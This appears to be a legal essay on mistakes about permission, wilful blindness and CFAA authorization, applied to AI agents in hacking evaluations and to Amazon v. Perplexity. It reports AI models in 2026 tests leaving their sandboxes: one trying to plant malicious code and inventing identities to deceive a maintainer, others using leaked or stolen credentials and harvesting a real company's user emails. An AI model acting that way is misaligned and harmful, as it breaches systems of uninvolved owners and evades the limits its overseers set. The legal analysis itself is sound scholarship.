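Ignorance of the law is ordinarily no excuse. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that "knowingly" usually requires awareness of the facts that make conduct criminal, but not awareness that it is criminal. Statutes that say "willfully" often require more, including knowledge that the act is unlawful. Cheek was charged under a tax statute of this kind, so he could argue that he had misunderstood the tax code.

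A mistake about permission isn't always clearly a mistake of fact or a mistake of law. Suppose a man enters a neighbour's shed to borrow a ladder. If he misheard "no" as "go", he has made a mistake of fact. If he heard "no" but thinks neighbours have a legal right to borrow ladders, he has made a mistake of law, which won't help him. Now suppose the neighbour's tenant said yes, but the lease reserves the shed for the owner. The man knows who said what. He is wrong about property law, because the tenant couldn't give permission, but not about whether entering without permission is a crime.

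Courts sometimes excuse this last sort of error. Rehaif's immigration status was also a legal question, and the Court treated it as "collateral", meaning that his error concerned a legal fact built into the offence. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), a restaurant owner had bought food stamps below face value, and the statute punished anyone who knowingly used them in a way "not authorized". The Court required proof that he knew his use was unauthorized, although the limits came entirely from statute and regulation, as did the limits on the doctors in *Ruan*.

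The label therefore matters less than how the crime is defined. If lack of permission is an element and the required mental state applies to it, an honest mistake about who could grant permission can defeat the charge. But if the crime requires knowledge only of the physical act, such as entering or taking, the same mistake may not be a defense.

The Code has a separate defense, described in *Understanding Criminal Law* (2018), for someone who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that turns out to be wrong. The Code's list of such statements includes an administrative "grant of permission", but a private client's assurance would not qualify. Here the belief does have to be reasonable, and the defendant has to prove the defense.

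### Wilful blindness

When a crime requires knowledge, the doctrine of wilful blindness prevents defendants from escaping liability by choosing not to learn the facts. The Supreme Court's modern test, stated in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), requires that the defendant subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court found this enough to treat the company as knowing that it was inducing patent infringement. Although this was a patent suit, the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, and criminal courts now use its version.

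The engineer would meet both parts if she strongly suspected that customers were on her list and told a colleague not to send her the customer register. She would meet neither if it never occurred to her to check. If she saw a modest risk and went ahead, she would be reckless, but recklessness would not prove knowledge.

Other versions have different requirements. The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, even if the person did not deliberately avoid learning the truth, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. A draft code by the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission would require only recklessness about the fact, but the person must also have avoided checking in order to escape criminal liability. *Willful Blindness* (Simons, 2022) cites a Minnesota environmental law that lets prosecutors prove knowledge by showing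 that someone took steps to shield himself from relevant information. Simons calls for more research into how ordinary people and lawyers understand terms such as "knowledge" and "recklessness". Such research would be useful because jurors have to apply these distinctions after hearing them once.

Under the Supreme Court's test, a person who sincerely believes she has permission is not wilfully blind. But the doctrine makes it harder for her to claim that her belief was sincere if she had an easy way to check and deliberately avoided using it.

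### The break-in at the Iowa courthouse

In September 2019, two security testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, broke into the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa, after midnight. They worked for Coalfire, a firm that the state's judicial branch had hired to test its security, and they carried a letter of authorization from state court officials.

*Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), a court filing that relies heavily on police video, is the testers' own account and the fullest one. They found a door unlocked, locked it and then got in anyway. They set off the alarm on purpose, waited for the police and met them with raised hands and the letter. A sergeant telephoned one of the officials who had signed it, and a deputy told the men they could go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and said that the building belonged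 to the county, not the courts. DeMercurio answered, "This is the address they gave us," but Leonard had both men arrested.

Prosecutors charged both men with third-degree burglary and possession of burglar's tools. The burglary charge alone carried up to five years in prison, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The men spent about 20 hours in jail, and a magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. In late October the county attorney reduced the charges to trespass, which Cityview's *Charges Significantly Reduced in Dallas County Courthouse Incident* (2019) likened to a traffic ticket. Prosecutors dropped all charges at the end of January 2020, according to Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020), so no criminal court ruled on the testers' belief that they were authorized.

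The testers may have been wrong about two separate things, or about neither. The first was the scope of the work they were hired to do. State officials said they had never meant to buy a night-time break-in. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a nonpartisan summary of a hearing, records their evidence that tests outside business hours needed approval and that they knew of no request for it. But the officials accepted that the contract allowed lockpicking. The testers said in their filing that the agreed rules permitted physical attacks between 6pm and 6am and named this courthouse. A court employee had also congratulated them the previous morning on getting into another building undetected. Even if they misread the contract, these facts make it easy to believe that they did so honestly.

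The other possible mistake was about who could give permission. OODA Loop quoted Leonard as saying the state "had no authority to authorize a break-in of this building". If he was right, the testers were like the man with the ladder, who had permission from someone who couldn't give it.

The burglary charge looks weak whichever view is right. Iowa's definition requires an intent to commit a felony, an assault or a theft inside, and the two men meant to write a security report. Trespass was the harder charge to answer because it depends more directly on the owner's permission. Under Iowa's code, everyone is presumed to know the law, but a defendant can present evidence of a mistake of fact or law that bears on an element of the crime. The letter, the phone call and the wait for the police would have helped the testers show that they genuinely believed they had permission.

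A warning from 2015 might have hurt the testers' case. The judicial branch told Coalfire that year that it did not control the courthouses, although, according to the hearing summary, Coalfire may not have been told again in 2019. A tester who remembered the warning and avoided asking about it could be accused of wilful blindness. But a statement to the company in 2015 doesn't show what two of its employees believed four years later.

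The testers sued the county and the sheriff in 2021 for false arrest, defamation and other wrongs. Federal judge Stephen Locher dismissed their constitutional claim in 2023 and sent the rest back to state court (Kauffman, 2023, *Lawsuit over 'authorized' courthouse burglary bounces back to state court*). Locher was inclined to agree that the judicial branch controls access to courthouses, but found it unclear how far that branch could act without officials such as the sheriff. The men therefore had no clearly established right not to be arrested in these circumstances.

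The county settled in January 2026 for $600,000, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, a statement by the testers' lawyer (Diaz, 2026). De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirmed their work was authorized. But the county paid in return for their dropping the suit, and the settlement did not decide whether the state's judges could let anyone break into a county's courthouse.

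## What counts as authorization under US computer-misuse law?

In Iowa, the sheriff and the state court officials disagreed about who could permit a break-in. The same question arises for computers under the CFAA, which makes access "without authorization" a crime. Congress never defined the phrase, so judges have had to decide who can authorize access and how an outsider is supposed to tell.

### The offences and their mental states

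Four of the Act's offences cover most of what an agent might do on a stranger's computer. Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets the required mental state separately for each part of an offence, and some parts require none.

| Offence | Access or act | Lack of authorization | Damage | Longest sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2): getting information by unauthorized access, or by exceeding authorized access | Intentional | Intentional, if the word reaches that far | Not required | One year; five in aggravated cases, such as hacking for profit |
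| § 1030(a)(5)(A): sending code or a command that causes damage | Knowing | Same doubt, but it is the damage that must be unauthorized | Intentional | Ten years with a listed harm, otherwise one; more if it injures or kills someone |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B): unauthorized access that causes damage | Intentional | As for (a)(2) | Reckless | Five years with a listed harm, otherwise one |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C): unauthorized access that causes damage and loss | Intentional | As for (a)(2) | No mental state | One year |

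The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more computers. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, so deleting a file counts. The Act covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. It also punishes attempts, which is relevant because Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code during the AISI test. The Act exempts lawfully authorized investigations by American police and intelligence agencies, but it has no exemption for companies that test AI models or for a British institute.

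Brackett's case shows how much the choice of offence matters. The software company's engineer and her agent were allowed to use the company's database. That rules out (a)(5)(B) and (C), which apply only to people who had no permission to use the computer at all. An insider can commit the (a)(2) offence by going beyond her permission, but only if she obtains information, and Brackett complains that the agent destroyed it. That leaves (a)(5)(A), which doesn't require unauthorized access. The engineer meant to delete data but thought it was the company's own test data, so her guilt depends on whether (a)(5)(A) requires intent only to cause damage, or intent to cause damage without authorization.

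### Does "intentionally" cover the lack of authorization?

It is similarly unclear what intent the access offences require. On a narrow reading, (a)(2) requires only that the defendant meant to access the computer. Someone who logs in to a stranger's server believing it is her own would meet that requirement. On a broader reading, the offence also requires that she meant to do so without permission.

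The history of the Act favours the wider reading. The 1984 version used the word "knowingly", which Congress changed to "intentionally" in (a)(2) in 1986. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its report that it was worried about a worker who properly signs on to a terminal and then enters somebody else's file by mistake. A prosecutor might say he has committed the crime because he "knowingly" used the terminal. The committee wanted to punish intentional acts of unauthorized access, but not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" ones.

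That helps a defendant who was wrong about whose computer it was, but the committee's example differs somewhat from this case. The committee's worker ends up in the wrong file by accident. Opus 4.7 entered the system it meant to enter but was wrong about whether that system was a permitted target. "Mistaken" covers that kind of error, though "inadvertent" probably doesn't. Judges also give committee reports less weight than they did in the 1980s.

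The structure of the Act gives stronger support for applying "intentionally" to the lack of permission. Under (a)(5)(C), a person can be guilty of causing damage without being at fault for the damage. If "intentionally" did not apply to the lack of permission either, a woman who logged in to a server she honestly believed was her own and accidentally broke it would be guilty of a crime, although she had done nothing blameworthy. The offence makes more sense if people are held responsible for the damage because they trespassed deliberately.

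Appeals courts have discussed the intent the law requires without deciding whether an honest but mistaken belief in authorization negates it. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-copying program that spread faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. He argued that prosecutors had to show he intended the harm. The Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage, but Morris was not claiming that he thought he had permission. In *United States v. Willis* (2007), the Tenth Circuit described the intent required by (a)(2) as an intent to obtain unauthorized access. It was rejecting an argument that prosecutors must prove intent to defraud, so an honest mistake was not at issue there either.

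The wider reading is probably right, especially after *Ruan*, which applied the mental state required for unlawfully prescribing drugs to the lack of authorization. Using someone else's computer with permission is ordinary, just as prescribing is for a doctor. But the Supreme Court has not yet applied that reasoning to the CFAA.

### Whose permission counts?

The two most important decisions on who can grant permission came a week apart in July 2016, both from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

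David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and was setting up a competitor. Korn/Ferry had cancelled computer access for him and two colleagues who left to join him. The colleagues got into its database with the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and let them use it. In *Nosal II*, the court held that "without authorization" means without permission, and that the assistant could not restore permission that her employer had revoked. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, fearing that the majority had made criminals of ordinary people who share passwords, because it had found no workable way to distinguish them from Nosal's colleagues.

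*Facebook v. Power Ventures* was harder, because the people who gave permission had accounts of their own. Power ran a website that combined a person's social networks in one place, and Facebook users let it send promotional messages through their accounts. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to new addresses and continued. PYMNTS, a trade publication, summarises the case as imposing liability for getting around the blocks after the letter. The court accepted that Power could reasonably have thought at first that the users' consent was enough, but that consent was no longer enough once the letter arrived.

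The court compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank may throw him out and ban him, even though his friend has agreed to let him open the box. He needs permission from the friend to open the box and from the bank to be in the building.

Under these decisions, permission has to come from whoever controls the target computer, or from someone they allow to grant it. An evaluator controls its own mock network and can authorize an agent to do anything there. But it cannot authorize the agent to enter a stranger's server, just as Nosal's assistant could not authorize his colleagues to go back into Korn/Ferry's database.

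The wording of a test prompt therefore cannot settle whether access was authorized. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and so reasonably concluded that the way out was part of the simulation too. Even if that is right, it concerns only what the models believed. The company whose 433 users Opus 4.7 found had never heard of the exercise, and the prompt could not give permission on its behalf. The access would have been just as unauthorized if the prompt had named the company as an approved target. Such a prompt could help show that someone honestly believed there was permission, but that belief would still be mistaken.

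Sometimes a system's owner consents only because of a mistake. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), a lawyer sent a company's internet provider a subpoena demanding every email that anybody at the company had sent or received. The demand was so broad that it was plainly unlawful, but the provider did not consult a lawyer and handed over 339 messages. When the company's staff sued, the Ninth Circuit borrowed a rule from trespass law that consent is no defence if the visitor knew, or probably if he should have known, that the owner misunderstood the nature of the intrusion. Under this rule, a man who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, but a restaurant critic who conceals his job is not, because the restaurant is getting the diner it expected.

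The court applied that rule to the Stored Communications Act, which protects email held by providers. The staff had also sued under the CFAA, but the court revived that claim on a different ground, that people other than a computer's owner can sue. *Theofel* is therefore persuasive but not binding on the meaning of "authorization" in the CFAA.

The reasoning in *Theofel* would matter where an agent obtains consent by deceit. If the maintainer in the AISI test had given in to Mythos 5's invented identities, he would have agreed to run what he believed was an honest contribution, and a court following *Theofel* would probably disregard his consent. But the "should have known" test only determines whether the consent was valid. To establish a crime, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the defendant acted with intent, and carelessly failing to notice the owner's mistake isn't enough.

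### Gates, public pages and the norms of trespass

Computer owners seldom give or refuse permission explicitly, so a visitor usually has to infer whether they have it from how the owner has set up the computer. The Supreme Court gave its main guidance on making that inference in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The Act defines that phrase, unlike "without authorization", as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Justice Barrett, for the majority, read this as covering people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular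 files or folders, but not people who enter an open part for a bad reason. She described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter the system, or a given area of it.

A user's purpose does not affect whether access is authorized. If Van Buren was entitled to access the database, taking a bribe to do so did not make his access unauthorized. By the same logic, an agent's access to a system that is closed to it does not become authorized just because the agent was only trying to win a game.

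In a footnote, the Court left open whether a limit on access must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can be just a written rule. Suppose an evaluator writes that an agent may attack machines A and B, and the agent attacks machine C, which also belongs to the evaluator. The agent has broken a written rule but may not have bypassed a technical barrier, so it is unclear whether it has exceeded its authorized access. If machine C belongs to a stranger, the footnote matters much less, because the evaluator's rules never gave the agent any access to exceed.

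In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees were likely to quit. LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter, as Facebook had done to Power, but the Ninth Circuit thought this letter probably made no difference under the CFAA. Facebook had been protecting accounts that required a password, whereas anybody with a browser could read the LinkedIn profiles. Because nobody needed permission to read them, LinkedIn had no permission to revoke. The case was at an early stage, so the court decided only that hiQ had raised a serious question. In the passage reprinted in Spill's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the judges found support for their reading in another part of the Act, which treats trafficking in passwords as a route to unauthorized access.

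They also quoted the law professor Orin Kerr, who wrote in 2016 that a requirement such as a password "divides open spaces from closed spaces on the Web". Kerr's article, *Norms of Computer Trespass*, starts from physical trespass. Few shops post a sign saying that customers may enter through the front door during opening hours but not through a window at night. People know this because they share an understanding of what kind of place a shop is, which entrances are meant for visitors, and what a particular visitor has permission to do. Kerr argues that authorization to use a computer depends on similar norms, and that judges disagree so much because the internet's norms are still new.

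He proposes that a web page is open to everyone unless its owner requires visitors to prove who they are. In his view, terms of use and blocks on particular internet addresses only hinder access, so bypassing them isn't trespass. Guessing a password or exploiting a flaw to get past the login page is trespass. He would also generally treat a person who uses a borrowed password on the account holder's behalf as authorized, which is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures* once the platform has objected.

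His account explains more of the cases than a purely technical test does, because it gives a reason why some barriers count and others don't. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what the norms are. People may broadly agree about strangers reading a web page, but they agree much less about software that can try every address on a network overnight.

The argument over norms came up again in 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) wrote that the case was still at the preliminary-injunction stage but important to follow. Two groups of civil-liberties organisations filed briefs opposing Amazon's claim that its customers' permission was not enough.

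EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, argued that the CFAA is a law against breaking into computers. Congress passed its first version in 1984, after a run of computer intrusions and the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military supercomputer. EFF warned that reading the Act broadly would let companies veto how the public uses information those companies have chosen to publish.

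The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) reached the same conclusion by considering the needs of reporters and academics, who use automated tools to detect things like discrimination in housing advertisements. Those tools mostly do what a person could do by hand, but faster. The ACLU feared that holding Perplexity liable would expose these researchers to prosecution for ordinary research.

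The opposing argument also has some force. EFF stressed that most Amazon pages are public, but customers' order histories aren't, and under *Power Ventures* a platform can refuse visitors to that part of its computers even when a customer invites them. The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity in August 2026, deciding the case on the question of who had accessed the computers, and Amazon has asked the full court to rehear it, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Whoever wins, the briefs offer little help to an evaluator whose agent has guessed a stranger's password, because even their narrow view of the Act treats that as breaking in.

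### When is an open door an invitation?

Suppose an agent in a hacking test strays onto a veterinary clinic's real server. The clinic is careless about security, and the agent has three ways to get in.

The agent gets past the clinic's login page by guessing that the username and password are both "admin". This is unauthorized access on every reading of the Act. Even a weak password shows that visitors need permission, and nothing in *Van Buren* requires a strong one. The program in *Morris* also guessed passwords. The result would be different if the clinic had printed the password on the page so that visitors could try a demonstration account.

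The agent may instead find an unauthenticated endpoint, an address where the clinic's software answers requests without checking who sent them, and use it to get the appointment list. Under *hiQ* and Kerr's account, the clinic has made the list public, whether or not it meant to. The best precedent for this argument involved AT&T, whose website would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the right serial number. Andrew Auernheimer and a friend used a script to guess the numbers and collected about 114,000 email addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The judges remarked in a footnote that nobody had shown that the script got past a password or other technical barrier.

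That remark didn't decide the case, and it concerned New Jersey's hacking law. A court could also distinguish the clinic from LinkedIn, which wanted people to read its profiles. The argument is weaker outside the web, because most people expect to be able to open a web page, but hardly anybody expects strangers to connect directly to a clinic's database, even one without a password.

An open endpoint also doesn't authorize damage. Even if the clinic left its appointment list where anyone could read it, it did not give permission to erase it. If the endpoint lets anyone delete appointments and the agent deletes them, a prosecutor can use (a)(5)(A), under which it doesn't matter how the agent got in.

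The third way in is a debug page, which shows developers the inner workings of a program and is supposed to be switched off before the program is open to the public. Just reading the page is much like using the endpoint. But debug pages sometimes reveal passwords, and if the agent uses one to enter the clinic's database, it has bypassed an access restriction with someone else's credentials. Mythos 5 did something similar when it used login details leaked by a security firm's scanner. Finding a password doesn't make the finder an authorized user, just as borrowing one didn't make Nosal's colleagues authorized users.

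Some debug pages also accept commands, and *Morris* is the closest precedent for using them. Morris's program got into some computers by running code through a debugging feature that administrators had left switched on in their email software. Anybody could send mail to those machines, but the Second Circuit held that a jury could find his use of the feature unauthorized because it was unrelated to the software's intended function.

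Tech Policy Lab's *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* takes the view that using a machine in an unexpected way is hacking only if it bypasses a security protocol. In a Nevada prosecution that fits this view, two gamblers had discovered a series of button presses that made video-poker machines pay out far too much. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the CFAA charge because the players had pressed only buttons that any player could press, and prosecutors later dropped it. Courts could reconcile this with *Morris* by asking whether the trick got the person into a part of the machine that was closed to the public. It probably did in the case of the clinic's debug page.

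The lack of a password or other barrier may make a mistake about permission easier to believe, even where it doesn't amount to authorization. A jury is more likely to accept that someone thought a page was public if it loaded without a password than if they had to guess one.

### What will prosecutors charge?

Justice Department policy settles some of these doubts in the defendant's favour. Section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for prosecutors allows a charge of access "without authorization" only if nobody with the authority to permit the access had permitted it under any circumstances, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized, and a prosecution would serve the department's goals, such as protecting privacy and security.

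So the department accepts the wider reading of "intentionally", at least for mistakes of fact. A person who mistakes a live server for a simulated one does not know the fact that makes her access unauthorized. The policy doesn't clearly protect someone who knows that the server belongs to a stranger but thinks her client's consent is legally enough, because her mistake is about the law rather than the facts, though *Ruan* might protect her.

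The policy lists evidence that could prove such knowledge: clear warnings to the defendant, the defendant's own words or behaviour, and technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed. It also takes a position on the question *Van Buren* left open. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, with a narrow exception for written rules that completely forbid access to a particular area. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough. But, following *Power Ventures*, prosecutors will treat permission as withdrawn once the defendant has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter.

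The policy also directs prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research, an instruction the Department of Justice first gave in 2022. The summer's intrusions fit the policy's definition of such research poorly, though AI companies could easily describe their hacking tests that way. The definition covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The information gained must also be used mainly to make that class of computers or services, or their users, safer. Anthropic and Irregular were measuring what a model could do, and nobody was trying to improve the security of the real company whose email addresses Opus 4.7 downloaded. The evaluators' better argument, which doesn't depend on the research exception, is that they never meant to access the company's computers.

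The 2022 policy still appears to be in force. The manual text is dated 19 May 2022, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quoted it as current in October. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) issued separate guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", its term for advanced AI. An official said companies should "scope agent authority", monitor agents in real time and welcome independent testing.

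That guidance does not redefine authorization. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, it creates no new legal obligations, and unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness and ask what the company's AI was authorized to do. An instruction to "follow the law" won't be enough to show that the company's controls worked. Similarly, an evaluator that tells an agent to "stay in scope" but leaves the internet connection open should not expect much credit for that instruction.

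Lawyers disagree about whether any of this could support a charge over the 2026 intrusions. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who helped develop its approach to good-faith research, told Johnson he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. After several incidents, in his view, another would be at least "knowing".

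Bailey's argument is stronger on the present text. A company that has read about the earlier incidents knows that its agent might get into a stranger's system, but the policy requires the company to have known, at the time of a particular access, the facts that made that access unauthorized. Awareness of a general risk looks more like recklessness, and the CFAA's access offences require intent. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that saw its agent inside a real system and let it continue.

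The policy restrains only federal prosecutors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. State prosecutors have their own hacking laws, and a victim who sues under § 1030(g) doesn't need the Justice Department's approval.

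## Who has accessed the computer, and whose intent counts?

The CFAA's access offences apply to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. When an agent breaks in, a prosecutor has to identify the person or company that accessed the computer and prove that this defendant did so intentionally. In a dispute about online shopping, an appeals court has ruled on who accesses a website when an agent is used. No court appears to have ruled on whose intent counts when an agent enters a computer that nobody told it to enter.

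### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, which shops on its user's instructions. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, but Perplexity launched the browser anyway. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) traces the dispute to Perplexity's decision not to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

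Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found that an agent's continued access could be unlawful once the website had prohibited it, even if the customer had agreed, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Her ruling relied on *Power Ventures*, which no court had applied to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal.

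At the hearing on 11 June, John Hinderaker, a district judge sitting with the panel, said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to Brittain's Reuters report, *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*. Perplexity would probably have lost under Tung's analogy, and Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) described the panel as sceptical of the company.

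The panel nevertheless sided with Perplexity on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion started from *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one. He read "whoever" in the statute to mean that a person must do the entering. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so only Perplexity and its users could have accessed the computers.

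The panel decided who had accessed Amazon's computers by looking at which computer communicated with them. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EFF's brief gave the clearest account of this process and that the panel found it consistent with both companies' descriptions of their systems. The panel concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

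*Power Ventures* did not bind the panel on this point, because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than that, so neither case was a close match.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Holding Perplexity liable would have required a novel reading of the Act, far from its purpose of preventing computer break-ins. That reading might also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for conspiring with Perplexity or helping it. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed too. That law defines access more broadly, but liability under it still depends on which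 person accessed the computer or caused the access.

The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote. It left open whether Perplexity is liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing the computer. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel did not decide whether the access was authorized or whether Amazon had proved enough loss. Amazon may continue to restrict agents through its terms of service.

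Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, leaving the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

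Following the traffic makes the answer depend on where the software runs, which the developer can change. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that agents increasingly run on the provider's servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, has its own virtual computer. If the Assistant worked that way, a court might find that Perplexity accessed the computer, even if the shopper and the request were the same.

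Wu would ask who the agent was acting for. A provider would normally share its user's permission and lose it only by using the session for its own projects. This test better distinguishes shopping from spying on a shopper's account, but it is one lawyer's proposal, and the panel's reasoning binds lower courts in the Ninth Circuit.

### When the laboratory is also the user

In a hacking test, the evaluator sets the task, starts the run and usually supplies the machines. The Ninth Circuit looked for the person who directed the agent and whose computer contacted Amazon's, and the evaluator usually fits both descriptions. The evaluator can be a company, because the definition of "whoever" that the panel quoted includes corporations. Wu's test gives the same answer, since the agent is working for the evaluator and there is no outside customer, like the Amazon shopper, whose permission the evaluator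 could share.

For the Hugging Face attack, that points to OpenAI, which supplied the models, the task and the test environment. AISI is in a similar position for its own tests. The Claude intrusions are less clear because Anthropic ran the models while Irregular built the exercise. A court that traced the network traffic would ask whose machines sent it, and the answer might depend on how the network was configured, which has little to do with blame.

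A defendant could object that the shopper asked the Assistant to go to Amazon, whereas nobody asked Opus 4.7 to enter a real company's database. If a man forgets his handbrake and his car rolls through a neighbour's window, we would not normally say he entered the house. A court might likewise hold that an evaluator has not "accessed" a computer its agent strayed into. The objection probably matters little in a criminal case, because an evaluator that never directed the agent to the victim would also deny it intended the access.

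The same gap can arise for ordinary users. A traveller might ask an agent in her browser to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the agent might guess the password to an airline's staff system to look for unpublished fares. *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that she accessed the system, because her computer sent the request. But she wanted a list of fares and had no idea that the agent would guess a password, so she may not have a guilty mind.

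### Can reckless testing be hacking?

The offence in section 1030(a)(5)(B) seems at first to avoid the problem because it uses the word "recklessly", and the evaluator may well have been reckless. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argue that the evaluator's conduct could support a prosecution. A capable model had the job of exploiting software flaws, its safeguards were deliberately off, and it had some connection to the internet. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

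But the offence has two steps. The defendant must first "intentionally" access a computer without authorization, and then "recklessly" cause damage as a result. A burglar who breaks into a house on purpose and carelessly knocks over a lamp fits that pattern. The man with the faulty handbrake doesn't, even if he was reckless to park on a hill, because recklessness satisfies only the second step. Cohen and colleagues quote both steps, but their argument mainly concerns the second.

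Laurie Voss, a software developer who co-founded the code registry npm and is not a lawyer, makes this objection in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026). Voss observes that every version of the offence that could apply requires intentional access, including those aimed at carelessness. The models cannot be defendants, and nobody at OpenAI told them to access Hugging Face. Voss finds that result absurd, arguing that a person who tells a bot to make as much money as possible should not escape all blame when it robs a bank.

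Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, by the legal journalist Joe Patrice, comes closer to finding a crime. The models tried to enter Hugging Face on purpose, used stolen credentials, and obtained information. If their purpose counts, the elements of the offence appear to be present. Patrice then asks who had the intent. He compares the test to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, since reducing safeguards is a standard way to measure what a model can do. OpenAI had also tried to contain the models, so he doubts that the company was criminally reckless.

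The comparison is fair for the brakes but less useful for judging the track. A crash test can still be reckless if the fence has a gap and there is a school on the other side. Whether OpenAI contained its test well enough is a question about care, and even very poor containment would not prove that the company intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thinks a criminal case would probably fail. Tech Policy Lab, which he co-directs, quotes him as saying that a company would have to be "at least reckless". He describes this as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Lawyers usually call that degree of certainty knowledge, so his standard is stricter than the word "reckless" suggests. Some legal experts in Eric Tucker's Associated Press report expected prosecutors to face an extremely high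 burden, partly because there was no evidence that companies had designed their models to hack other networks.

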